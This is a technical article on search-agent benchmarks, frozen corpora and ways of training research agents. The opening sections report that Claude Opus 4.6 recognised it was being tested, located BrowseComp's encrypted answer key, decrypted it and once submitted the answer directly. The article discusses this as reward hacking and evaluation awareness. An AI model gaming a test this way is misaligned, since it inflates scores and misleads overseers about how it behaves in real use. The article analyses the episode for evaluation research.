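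In the other two, the model inferred that it was being tested and obtained the answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. One of these runs began with an ordinary search that used around 30 million tokens and covered sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model noted that the question was oddly specific. It considered whether the question came from a test, or was unanswerable and meant to see whether it would admit that it couldn't find an answer. It then checked known tests by name, ruled out one after comparing 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. It found the scrambled answers, unscrambled them and confirmed the right one with a normal web search. In the second run, the model submitted the answer without confirming it.

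Sixteen other runs attempted the same thing and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, the model searched for the test instead of continuing its original search, and never gave a usable answer. The attempts affected 18 of 1,266 questions, or about 1.4%.

Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions from the multi-agent runs, and Opus 4.6 still answered eight of them correctly. For single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes similar corrections for that model.

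| Model | Agents | Newly flagged | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | several | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | one | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | several | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

The Decoder gives a rate of 0.87% for Opus 4.6 with several agents (11 of the 1,266 questions) and 0.24% with one (three questions). These rates include the ordinary leaks, so they don't measure how often the model recognised the test. The evidence that several agents are more prone to finding leaked answers is weak, although they run more searches and so have more chances to find one. The three single-agent cases exclude any that Anthropic had caught earlier, and for Sonnet 4.6 the two counts were almost equal.

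### Separating the model from the test

Accounts of the episode disagree about how serious it was. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the behaviour as misuse. Anthropic doesn't consider it a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such sources. *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects to the word "decrypted". It argues that the key was public and stored with the answers, so the model followed published instructions and broke no real protection. The model failed where a site required a login.

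The critic is right about the code-breaking, which shows only that Opus 4.6 can write a short program. More importantly, the model inferred from a question's style that it was being tested, identified the test among many candidates and looked for its answers, all without being asked to. Researchers call the first step *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The Decoder mentions earlier research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an agent, scored 0.95 at telling tests from real tasks. Opus 4.6 went further by using what it had inferred to get the answer.

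Anthropic's defence is reasonable on the question of disobedience. If a user really wanted to know the title of the river-ice paper, any public page that gave it would be a legitimate source. But submitting an answer straight from the answer key skips the research the task was meant to require, so the second case counts as reward hacking. The first case is less clear, because the model then found proper evidence for the answer.

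The test's designers scrambled the answers to keep them out of search results and training data, but an agent that can run code can unscramble them. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.7 points when Anthropic removed nine leaked answers, but the gaps between the leading models are also small. Astra and Opus 5, for example, are 0.7 points apart. Unless developers search for leaks equally thoroughly, differences of that size can't show which model is better at research.

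Evaluation awareness matters more for safety tests than for BrowseComp. A model that recognises a research test can at most inflate its score. In a safety test, a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, and the result would then be misleading about its behaviour in ordinary use.

### BrowseComp-Plus: the same questions, a fixed collection

Chen and colleagues built a fixed document collection to replace the live web for BrowseComp. OpenAI had published only questions and answers, so the team first had to find pages that supported each answer. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find evidence for every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and the team couldn't download all the pages for another 137.

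Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and confirmed that a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The 830 questions that passed had an average of 6.1 *evidence documents* each, including 2.9 *gold documents*. Gold documents contain the answer, sometimes only by implication. For example, if the answer is the number of papers someone has written, a list of the papers counts as gold.

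Searching would be too easy if the corpus contained only evidence, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones. They ran these through Google and added the results as distractors. The final corpus has 100,195 documents.

The 436 discarded questions were not all faulty. Astra's 91.5% on the original test is about 1,158 correct answers. At most 830 of those were on retained questions, so it must have answered at least about 328 of the discarded ones correctly, or three quarters of them, some possibly with the help of leaks.

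### The search engine's share

Because the corpus is fixed, researchers can change the search engine and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of the five top-ranked documents.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
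| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

With the better search engine, GPT-4.1 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. Its score rose to 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence documents instead of having it search, so it can nearly always work out the answer once it has the evidence. With the same search engine, GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1, so the agent's searching matters as much as the engine. The benefit of a better engine also depends on the agent. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 21 points but Qwen3-32B's by only seven, because Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average.

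Searching with the whole question finds little of the evidence. BM25 returns 1.2% of it in the first five results, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B returns 14.5%. An agent has to break the question into parts and use what it learns from one search to write the next.

The fixed setting also helps researchers measure small improvements. In *CAFE* (2026), training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%. On the live web, a change in the search engine between the two measurements could have caused a difference of that size.

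### Evidence not found, evidence not used

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) used the human labels to examine where runs go wrong. They ran six open-weight models on all 830 questions, with the same harness and Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the search engine. The agents could search, again seeing the first 512 tokens of five documents, or open a document in full. Each run had a limit of 128 turns and 150 minutes.

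| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Median searches | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

Suppose $G(q)$ is the set of gold documents for question $q$, and $G^*(\xi)$ is the set of those that appeared in the search results of run $\xi$. Liu and Zhu sort every unsuccessful run into one of two groups:

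- In a *retrieval gap*, $G^*(\xi)$ is empty. The agent never found a document containing the answer.
- In a *utilisation gap*, $G^*(\xi)$ contains at least one document. The agent found the answer's source but still gave a wrong answer or none.

For five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of failures were retrieval gaps, meaning the agent failed to find a gold document. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48.0%. Kimi failed to find a gold document on about 15% of all questions, and found one but failed to use it on 16%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, a model Alibaba trained for this kind of research, the figures were about 27% and 21%.

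These totals combine wrong answers with runs that ended without an answer, and the two have different causes. When Kimi gave a wrong answer, it had found a gold document about three quarters of the time. When it gave no answer, it had usually found none. The same pattern holds for Tongyi DeepResearch, which often reached its input limit. Liu and Zhu state that its unfinished runs had often found gold documents, but their figures imply that about 62% of them had not. For both agents, a wrong answer was more likely to come from misusing evidence the agent had found than from failing to find it.

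The two groups are also less distinct than their definitions imply. A document counts as found if it appears in the results, even if the answer comes after the first 512 tokens and the agent never opens the full text. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of questions, none of the gold documents has the answer in its opening. In some utilisation gaps, therefore, the agent never saw the answer. In others, it had found only some of the gold documents, which was true of 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilisation gaps.

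Finding the evidence clearly matters, though. On 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others didn't, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. The 2.2% figure also suggests that the models had not memorised many of these answers in training.

Liu and Zhu attribute up to a fifth of some agents' wrong answers to formatting, because the text closely resembled the intended answer. They say these losses would be easy to recover. The true share is probably smaller, because similar text can still be wrong, as with "March 1987" and "March 1978", and the grader was a language model that should already have tolerated differences in formatting.

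### When more searching helps

Among the six agents, those that searched more did not score higher. GLM 5.1 scored highest with the fewest searches, and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest with the most. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches turned up no new evidence, and agents found most of their evidence early. Unsuccessful runs lasted about two to three times as long as successful ones.

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, it made 24 searches per question instead of two, and its score rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. Anthropic also saw gains from letting Opus 4.6 run longer. Both findings can be true, because the same model can gain from more effort even if the number of searches is a poor guide to which of two models is better. Agents keep searching when they haven't found the answer, so long runs are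 often a sign of failure.

Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of the correct answers. That would save money in ordinary use, but in a test, an agent that scores 74% would lose about six points even if it kept 92% of its correct answers.

The content of the searches made more difference. gpt-oss-120b repeated nearly the same query in 5% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 almost never did. But no single strategy worked best on every question. GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate early and check it. This failed on a question about a US state, because the model misread a clue about a border, decided the place was in India and explained away the clues that didn't fit. Kimi K2.6 answered the same question by trying one state after another, and found the right one in 37 searches. On another question, Kimi made 90 searches without settling on anything,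 while GLM 5.1 identified a key person and answered correctly.

### What a frozen corpus gives up

Liu and Zhu repeated part of their study on the live web, with four of the agents and 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. GLM 5.1 again scored highest, at 64.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 61.5%. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of failures, a larger share than on the frozen corpus. Part of the increase may come from a stricter definition of successful retrieval. The live web has no human labels, so a model judged whether each run had gathered enough facts to answer the question, rather than checking whether it had found one gold document.

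GLM 5.1 needed about 65 tool calls per question on the live web, compared with a median of 14 searches and two page visits on BrowseComp-Plus's frozen corpus. One likely reason is that every document in the corpus was included for its relevance to one of the 830 questions, so an agent doesn't have to sort through pages from the rest of the web.

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding millions of general web documents, which made the collection nearly 100 times as large (they give the factor as ten). Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Qwen3-Embedding-8B remained the better search engine, but its lead with Qwen3-32B shrank from about seven points to less than two. The order of the agents changed with BM25, although the paper concludes that size doesn't change the ranking of search engines or agents. Search-R1, another weak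 model, led Qwen3-32B by three questions on the original collection and trailed it by six on the larger one, though gaps this small could be chance. The test included no stronger agents, so it is unclear how much a larger collection would affect GPT-5.

*CORE* (2026) uses a version of the test with a much larger frozen corpus. The documents come from ClimbMix, a general web collection of 553 million documents that other researchers built for different purposes. Questions stay in this version only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirm that the collection supports every step of the reasoning. Using a general collection removes the bias towards relevant documents, but the checks drop any question whose evidence is missing from it.

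Like CUA-Gym's mock applications, even a large frozen corpus gives agents no practice with slow or blocked pages. Agents also can't find anything published after the corpus was collected. Answers can still leak through training data, because the questions and answers are the same as in BrowseComp. But a frozen corpus does prevent an agent from finding a newly leaked answer during a run, as long as the harness gives the agent no other internet access. It also makes searches cheap to repeat, which is why OpenResearcher and, in part, Tongyi DeepResearch use frozen collections for training.

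## Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher: producing research trajectories for training

Training a research agent requires thousands of hard questions, each with a trajectory, which is a record of someone working through the question. People rarely record every search they make during hours of research, so Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had language models write the questions and produce the trajectories. Its agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 43.4% of BrowseComp's questions in September 2025. OpenResearcher, an academic project from 2026, collected over 97,000 trajectories from a larger model that searched a fixed collection of documents. In one of its experiments, a model trained only on failed trajectories did as well as one trained only on successful ones.

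### Why easy questions teach little

Older question sets also require an agent to combine facts from several pages, but most of their questions take only two to five searches, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenResearcher*. An agent trained on them gets little practice in abandoning a bad lead, choosing among clues or deciding when it has enough evidence.

Paying people to write harder questions and record their solutions is slow and expensive, so the pipeline in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses synthetic data at every stage. Like BrowseComp's writers, it starts from a known answer, which makes an agent's result easy to check.

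### From a graph of facts to a question

The fullest account of the method comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, a paper on another agent from Tongyi Lab. The pipeline has four steps:

- A model starts from one entity, such as a person or a building, and searches the web for related entities. It stores them in a *knowledge graph*, in which each entity is a point and each fact is a link between points.
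- A random walk along the links picks out a small connected part of the graph.
- A model writes a question about one entity in that part and uses the others as clues.
- The model blurs the question by replacing names, dates and numbers with vaguer descriptions.

Earlier pipelines expanded outwards from the first entity, producing a tree where each clue led to the next. WebSailor-V2's graph also has loops, so several clues can describe the same entity from different directions, and the agent has to combine them.

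Blurring doesn't help if a model already knows the answer. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later project with a similar method, discards every question that the model producing its trajectories can answer without searching. Tongyi Lab filters by difficulty later, when it selects questions for reinforcement learning.

Tongyi Lab prints some finished questions but not the graphs behind them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-9K*, show enough of their own pipeline to follow a question from its facts to its wording. They instruct a model to link five or six entities in a chain, so that no single web page covers more than two neighbouring ones. The model then turns the chain into one paragraph without proper names, exact dates or exact places. Their sample question asks for the name of a library:

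| Entity | Description in the question |
|---|---|
| Moses | a legendary lawgiver who confronted a monarch |
| Mount Sinai | a mountain with commandments on stone tablets |
| St Catherine's Monastery | an ancient monastic fortress at its foot |
| Codex Sinaiticus | one of the oldest surviving biblical manuscripts |
| Constantin von Tischendorf | a 19th-century scholar with debated methods of acquisition |
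| Leipzig University Library | an academic library in a city once divided during the Cold War |

The question is easier than it looks. Anyone who recognises the manuscript can look it up and find the monastery, Tischendorf and Leipzig on the same page, so the rule about web pages failed here. Peng and colleagues argue for this reason that the number of linked facts is a poor measure of difficulty. They concentrate on a smaller unit:

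$$C(a) \Rightarrow a \xrightarrow{r} z$$

The agent identifies an unnamed entity $a$ from a set of descriptions $C(a)$, then uses the entity's name to search for a related fact $z$. In the library question, an agent may need to do this only once, for the manuscript.

The last clue is also wrong. Leipzig was in East Germany, but the divided city was Berlin. An agent that checks every clue would have good reason to reject the expected answer.

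One of the three sample questions from Tongyi Lab has a worse fault. It concerns trisilylamine, a molecule with three silicon groups around a nitrogen atom. The agent has to calculate the percentage by which the silicon–nitrogen bond lengthens when a carbon group replaces one of the silicon groups, and say which orbital interaction weakens most. The stated answer leaves out the percentage and names an interaction that involves a silicon–carbon bond, which neither molecule has. A grader using this answer would mark a competent chemist's answer wrong. Three samples are too few to show how common such faults are, but Tongyi Lab chose these ones to print.

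### Mid-training on agent data

Tongyi DeepResearch started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. A base model like this is trained mostly on ordinary web text, with few examples of planning a search or reacting to the results. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that fine-tuning then has to teach the model to behave as an agent and to imitate expert runs at the same time, and that the two goals interfere.

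Tongyi Lab therefore added a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but mostly on text about agents at work. Some of this text consists of complete trajectories, but much of it consists of three other kinds of sample. The first breaks a question into parts and proposes an initial search. The second gives the model a question with the necessary facts and has it reason to the answer. The third takes a step from an existing trajectory, adds other actions the agent could have taken, and presents the step as a choice among them. Language models can write most of this text without calling a search engine, so it is easy to produce in bulk. The samples are up to 32,000 tokens long at first and up to 128,000 later. The training also includes some general text to keep the model from losing other abilities.

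The technical report doesn't compare the finished agent with one that skipped this stage. The closest comparison is WebSailor-V2, which started from a related Qwen model and went straight to fine-tuning. It scored 35.3% on BrowseComp, eight points less than Tongyi DeepResearch, but the two also differ in their starting models and later training data. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares versions of its small models with and without mid-training and finds that the benefit survives later fine-tuning. *MidTool* (2026) adds an open dataset for mid-training.

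### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For supervised fine-tuning, other open models attempted the synthetic questions, and Tongyi Lab kept only their high-quality trajectories. The agent learned to work in two modes. In the first, it sees the full history of its run. In the second, it sees only the question, a running summary, and its latest action and result:

$$S_t, \tau_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

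Here $S_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $a_t$ the latest action and $o_t$ its result. The model uses these to write a new summary $S_t$, a thought $\tau_{t+1}$ and the next action $a_{t+1}$. A run can then continue for a long time without filling the model's input, but any fact missing from the summary is lost.

For reinforcement learning, Tongyi Lab used a version of GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The lab first had the fine-tuned model attempt each question several times, then dropped the questions it always or never solved, since they provide no training signal. As the agent improved, a separate process kept searching the full set for questions that had become moderately difficult and used them to replace questions the agent had mastered.

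Tongyi Lab also left some failed runs out of training, such as those that hit the length limit before giving an answer, because training on every failure eventually made the model collapse. This kept training stable, but the agent received no penalty for searching until it hit the limit. That may be one reason 38% of its runs in Liu and Zhu's study of BrowseComp-Plus ended without an answer.

Finally, Tongyi Lab averaged the parameters of several versions of the model with different strengths.

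### A simulator and a managed live web

Another problem with reinforcement learning on the live web is that search services fail, respond slowly and return different results for the same query, so an agent can fail even when it searches sensibly. Tongyi Lab used a pair of environments for both WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch.

The first is a simulator with an offline copy of Wikipedia, local search tools, and questions that the same pipeline generated for this collection. It is fast and costs little, so the researchers used it to test algorithms and data. The second, used for final training, is the live web, accessed through software that caches results, limits the rate of requests, retries failed calls and switches to a backup search provider when necessary.

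There is little evidence that gains in the simulator carry over to the live web. The technical report shows only that the agent's reward rose along a similar curve in both environments. The algorithm evidently works in both, but a change that helps on Wikipedia might do nothing on the live web. Testing this would require training several variants in both environments and checking whether the same ones perform best. *WebSailor-V2* doesn't include such a comparison, and the technical report mentions a notable gap between simulation and reality.

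The benefit of the final stage is much clearer. Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-V2's score on BrowseComp from 24.4% to 35.3%, and the share of questions it solved at least once in three attempts also rose. On two easier tests, that share hardly changed but single attempts succeeded more often, so the agent mainly became more reliable at questions it could already solve.

Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly on BrowseComp's test questions, which would have made any BrowseComp score meaningless. The results were worse than with synthetic questions. They suspect that a small set of human-written questions is too noisy to learn from. The questions may also have been too hard, since the fine-tuned model answered only about a quarter correctly.

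### What has overtaken Tongyi DeepResearch

Tongyi Lab measured most of its scores on 16 September 2025 and averaged three runs. The agent scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, 32.9% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 70.9% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. OpenAI's o3 and Deep Research agent scored higher on BrowseComp, at 49.7% and 51.5%, although Tongyi Lab claims the top score on nearly every benchmark in its comparison. A heavier mode of Tongyi's agent, in which several copies research the same question and another model combines their reports, reached 58.3% on BrowseComp.

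By late 2026 these scores were far below the best. Peng and colleagues list 46.0% on BrowseComp for OpenSeeker-V2, another open search agent, and 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model. The leading closed models score about 91%.

### OpenResearcher: search, open and find

OpenResearcher produces trajectories entirely offline. Li and colleagues took about 6,000 questions from MiroVerse, an existing collection of hard research questions. They searched the live web once for each question, using both the question and its answer, and collected about 10,000 gold documents that support the answers. They mixed these with 15 million ordinary web pages, so an agent has to find a few useful pages among many irrelevant ones.

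The agent has three actions. *Search* returns ten results with short excerpts, *open* shows a whole page, and *find* locates an exact phrase on the open page. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the teacher, the model whose trajectories the student imitates. It attempted each question 16 times without seeing the answer, and 56.7% of the trajectories were correct.

OpenResearcher estimates that the same searches would have cost $5,760 with one commercial service and $28,800 with another. It lists the cost of the offline version as zero, but that leaves out hardware, and the teacher occupied 64 GPUs for about two days. At the lower price, the saving is modest. The greater advantage of the offline version is that other researchers can repeat the runs and see exactly when an agent found a gold document.

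The student model was a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, about the same size as Tongyi DeepResearch. Fine-tuning it on about 55,000 correct trajectories took roughly eight hours on eight GPUs.

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 20.8% | 10.6% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OpenResearcher | 54.8% | 26.3% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 44.5% | 43.4% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

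The last three tests use the live web, so imitating offline trajectories helps there too. But the gain was 34 points on the frozen collection and only about 16 on the original BrowseComp, where Tongyi DeepResearch is well ahead. One likely reason is that OpenResearcher's training used the same search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, as its BrowseComp-Plus test. Tongyi DeepResearch trained with live search tools and also benefited from reinforcement learning.

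The lead over Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus is also uncertain, because Liu and Zhu measured that agent at 52.2%. Harnesses can make an even larger difference. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, answered 62.2% of the questions with OpenResearcher's three tools but 38.0% in Liu and Zhu's study.

Some of this difference comes from the tools. With search alone, the teacher scored 43.9%. Opening pages raised this to 56.4%, and *find* added the rest and reduced the number of tool calls. More steps also helped, up to about 100 per run.

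### Failed trajectories taught as much as correct ones

Most pipelines keep only trajectories that end in a correct answer. Li and colleagues tested this filter by training three student models with the same settings. The model trained only on correct trajectories scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, the one trained only on incorrect trajectories scored 55.1%, and the one trained on a mixture scored 54.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by five questions out of 830.

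This makes sense if the student mostly learns how to search. Fine-tuning imitates every step of a trajectory, and the wrong answer is only the last step. An agent that ends up with the wrong person may still have split the question sensibly, opened promising pages and given up on bad leads. The researchers had also removed runs with malformed tool calls or no final answer, so even the runs with wrong answers were fairly orderly.

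The incorrect set, however, contained more tool calls in total, roughly 3.0 million against 2.1 million. It had about 42,000 trajectories averaging 71.7 calls each, while the correct set had 55,000 averaging 38.4. Each step in an incorrect trajectory may have taught the model less, with the larger number of steps making up for it. The incorrect trajectories also probably came from harder questions.

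The test also measures only accuracy. A student trained on thousands of confident wrong answers might be more likely to give one when it should report that it found nothing. And the finding applies only to imitation, since reinforcement learning relies on correct grades to determine which runs to reinforce.

Removing the gold documents from the collection had a much larger effect. The teacher still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, down from 56.9%, so it must have used other pages or its own memory. But a student trained to imitate these trajectories scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% for the untrained model.

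In this respect, the student learned far less from trajectories that were 43.8% correct than from trajectories that were all wrong. This may be because the failed runs came from a collection in which searching could lead to evidence. Without gold documents, the student may have learned to search in vain and then answer from memory, which works much better for a model as large as the teacher. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the comparison score of 54.8% matches the main model's, and that model probably trained on more data, since the teacher made only four attempts per question in this experiment instead of 16. But less data alone wouldn't explain a score below the untrained model's.

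Recorded evidence could therefore be a better filter than the final answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents answered correctly in 86.7% of runs in which they opened a gold document, compared with 61.8% of runs in which one merely appeared in the search results. This filter is easy to apply offline, where researchers know which documents are gold.

### PrimeSeeker: short trajectories with little repetition

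Peng and colleagues judged trajectories by what the agent does along the way. They compared their own collection with three others that researchers use to train search agents:

| Collection | Trajectories | Tool calls | Tokens | Repeated searches | Repeated page visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 12,974 | 25.0 | 12,300 | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| OpenSeeker | 11,677 | 47.0 | 73,900 | 1.6% | 10.3% |
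| REDSearcher | 10,001 | 65.1 | 56,400 | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| PrimeSeeker | 9,221 | 19.5 | 37,800 | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The figures for tool calls and tokens are averages per trajectory. PrimeSeeker's trajectories have the fewest calls and the least repetition, but the repetition measure counts only exact repeats, so an agent that reworded the same fruitless search 20 times would show no repetition.

Although PrimeSeeker was fine-tuned on cleaner data, it scored 34.3% on 200 BrowseComp questions, well below Tongyi DeepResearch's 43.4% on the full set. But it searched efficiently. On 100 questions from xbench-DeepSearch, with up to 300 tool calls allowed per question, it solved 91% with an average of 22 calls, while MiroThinker, an agent built for long runs, solved 85% with 100. These rates are too high for ordinary use because each system could try again until a judge with the reference answer accepted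 its answer, and users have no such judge.

PrimeSeeker also keeps a list of the facts that support each question's answer and uses it in reinforcement learning. A run earns 0.1 for each intermediate fact it establishes, even if its final answer is wrong. Correct runs also earn 0.2 for each fact that directly supports the answer, and the total bonus is capped at 0.5. An agent that identifies the Codex Sinaiticus and Tischendorf but names the wrong library would get some credit. On a 200-question BrowseComp test, the score rose to 39.2% with this bonus, compared with 32.8% when only correct answers were rewarded. On a 200-question test from the Chinese version, rewarding only correct answers scored higher, 47.5% to 42.3%, so the evidence for the bonus is mixed.

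### Seer: learning to predict what a search will bring

Trajectories can also improve an agent without changing its parameters. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used them to train two helper models. The first, a simulator, learned from 700,000 real tool calls to predict what a search or page visit will return. Failed runs are as useful as successful ones for training the simulator, because the search engine's responses are real in both.

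The second model estimates how promising an unfinished run is. For a run that ends at step $T$, its training target at step $t$ is

$$G_t = 0.95^{\,T-t} R$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Ten steps before a correct answer, the target is about 0.60. At every step of a failed run it is 0, so this model needs failures to learn what a poor run looks like.

Before each step, the agent proposes several actions. The simulator predicts the result of each, and the second model scores the predictions. The agent carries out only the chosen action, so the method requires more computation but no extra searches. With 32 proposals per step, Qwen3.5-4B answered 41.7% of GAIA's questions correctly, up from 13.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter version answered 50.5%, up from 22.3%.

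The predicted results are less useful than real ones. With four proposals, the smaller agent scored 29.1% using simulated results and 38.8% when it carried out all four actions before choosing. The second model's scores are also unreliable for finding the best action. For a very large agent on GAIA, its choice among four actions matched that of GPT-5.5, which had seen the correct answer, 25% of the time, no better than random choice if the four actions were all different. The same agent gained only about four points on GAIA with 32 proposals. Seer may therefore help mainly by steering weak agents away from clearly bad actions.

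### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student model trained to imitate a teacher model's trajectories rarely outperforms the teacher. OpenResearcher's student scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, about seven points below its teacher. A student model may also copy decisions that depended on knowledge it doesn't have, as the experiment without gold documents suggests.

PrimeSeeker could add to this problem. Software highlighted useful passages on the pages its teacher opened, and Peng and colleagues removed the highlights before training. The student therefore trains on examples in which the teacher goes straight to the right sentence on a long page for no visible reason. A model checks that each step makes sense without the highlights, and the student is never shown facts that weren't on the page, but it still has to imitate choices the teacher made with the highlights' help.

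Errors can also pass through several generations of models. Tongyi DeepResearch learned from the trajectories of other open models, and Wu and colleagues then used it as the teacher model for DeepResearch-9K. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 55.8% of their 9,000 questions correctly, but only 23.7% of the hardest third.

Even trajectories that reach the correct answer can teach bad habits. In the library question, the agent finds that part of the manuscript is in Leipzig and decides that this fits the clue about a divided city because Leipzig was in East Germany. A filter for correct answers keeps this trajectory, and a student model that imitates it learns to explain away a clue that doesn't fit. GLM 5.1 made the same kind of mistake on BrowseComp-Plus when it placed a US state in India.

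Reinforcement learning lets an agent find strategies its teacher never showed it, but it wouldn't correct this habit, because the expected answer is Leipzig. An agent that ignores the false clue earns a reward of 1, and one that insists on a divided city earns 0.

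## DR Tulu: grading long research reports with rubrics

Tongyi DeepResearch learned from questions with one short correct answer, which a grader can compare with the agent's answer. But suppose a user asks whether a city should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones. Two good reports could draw on different sources and reach different recommendations, so there is no single reference answer. The reward then has to come from a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the report includes the cost of charging equipment. If the list never changes, an agent in training can learn to satisfy it without writing better reports.

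DR Tulu is an open research agent from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained with grading criteria that change as the agent changes. It has only 8 billion parameters, but its average score on four report benchmarks is about the same as that of OpenAI's Deep Research agent. However, the changing criteria seem to account for only a small part of its improvement, and the benchmarks are better at measuring what a report covers and cites than whether it is true.

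### Writing and retiring criteria

In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a model judge compares a report $y$ on question $x$ with each criterion $r_k$, which has a weight $w_k$. The judge's verdict $J$ is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Only positive weights count in the score's denominator, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

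The easiest way to get criteria is to have a language model write them from memory, but only 22% of the criteria written this way stated a specific fact that the report should contain. The rest were vaguer, such as "the response should discuss benchmarks", which a report can satisfy with a passing mention or made-up claims. Shao and colleagues therefore search the web or scientific papers for each question before training and give the results to the model that writes the criteria, which raised the share of specific criteria to 56%. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

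The list of criteria grows as the agent learns. At each training step, the agent writes eight reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with the agent's search results and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found facts that the list doesn't cover yet. Negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores the reports.

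After each step, software removes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps at most five. This suits GRPO, where a criterion that adds the same amount to every reward has no effect. But a criterion can separate the reports without being important, and random scores from the judge would also have a large standard deviation.

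In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about language models that retrieve documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the report mention the first paper on the method. The model sometimes wrote Python code for analysing survey data instead of a survey paper. New criteria penalised the code, and the model produced it less often than in a run that used only the initial criterion.

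### A criterion that reverses the order

In an invented example, two reports answer the question about buses. Report A is mostly passages pasted from its sources. Report B explains the evidence in its own words but leaves out winter driving.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares lifetime costs, including charging equipment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives evidence on loss of range in winter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
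| Counts emissions from generating the electricity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes another city's experience | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.95** | **0.80** |

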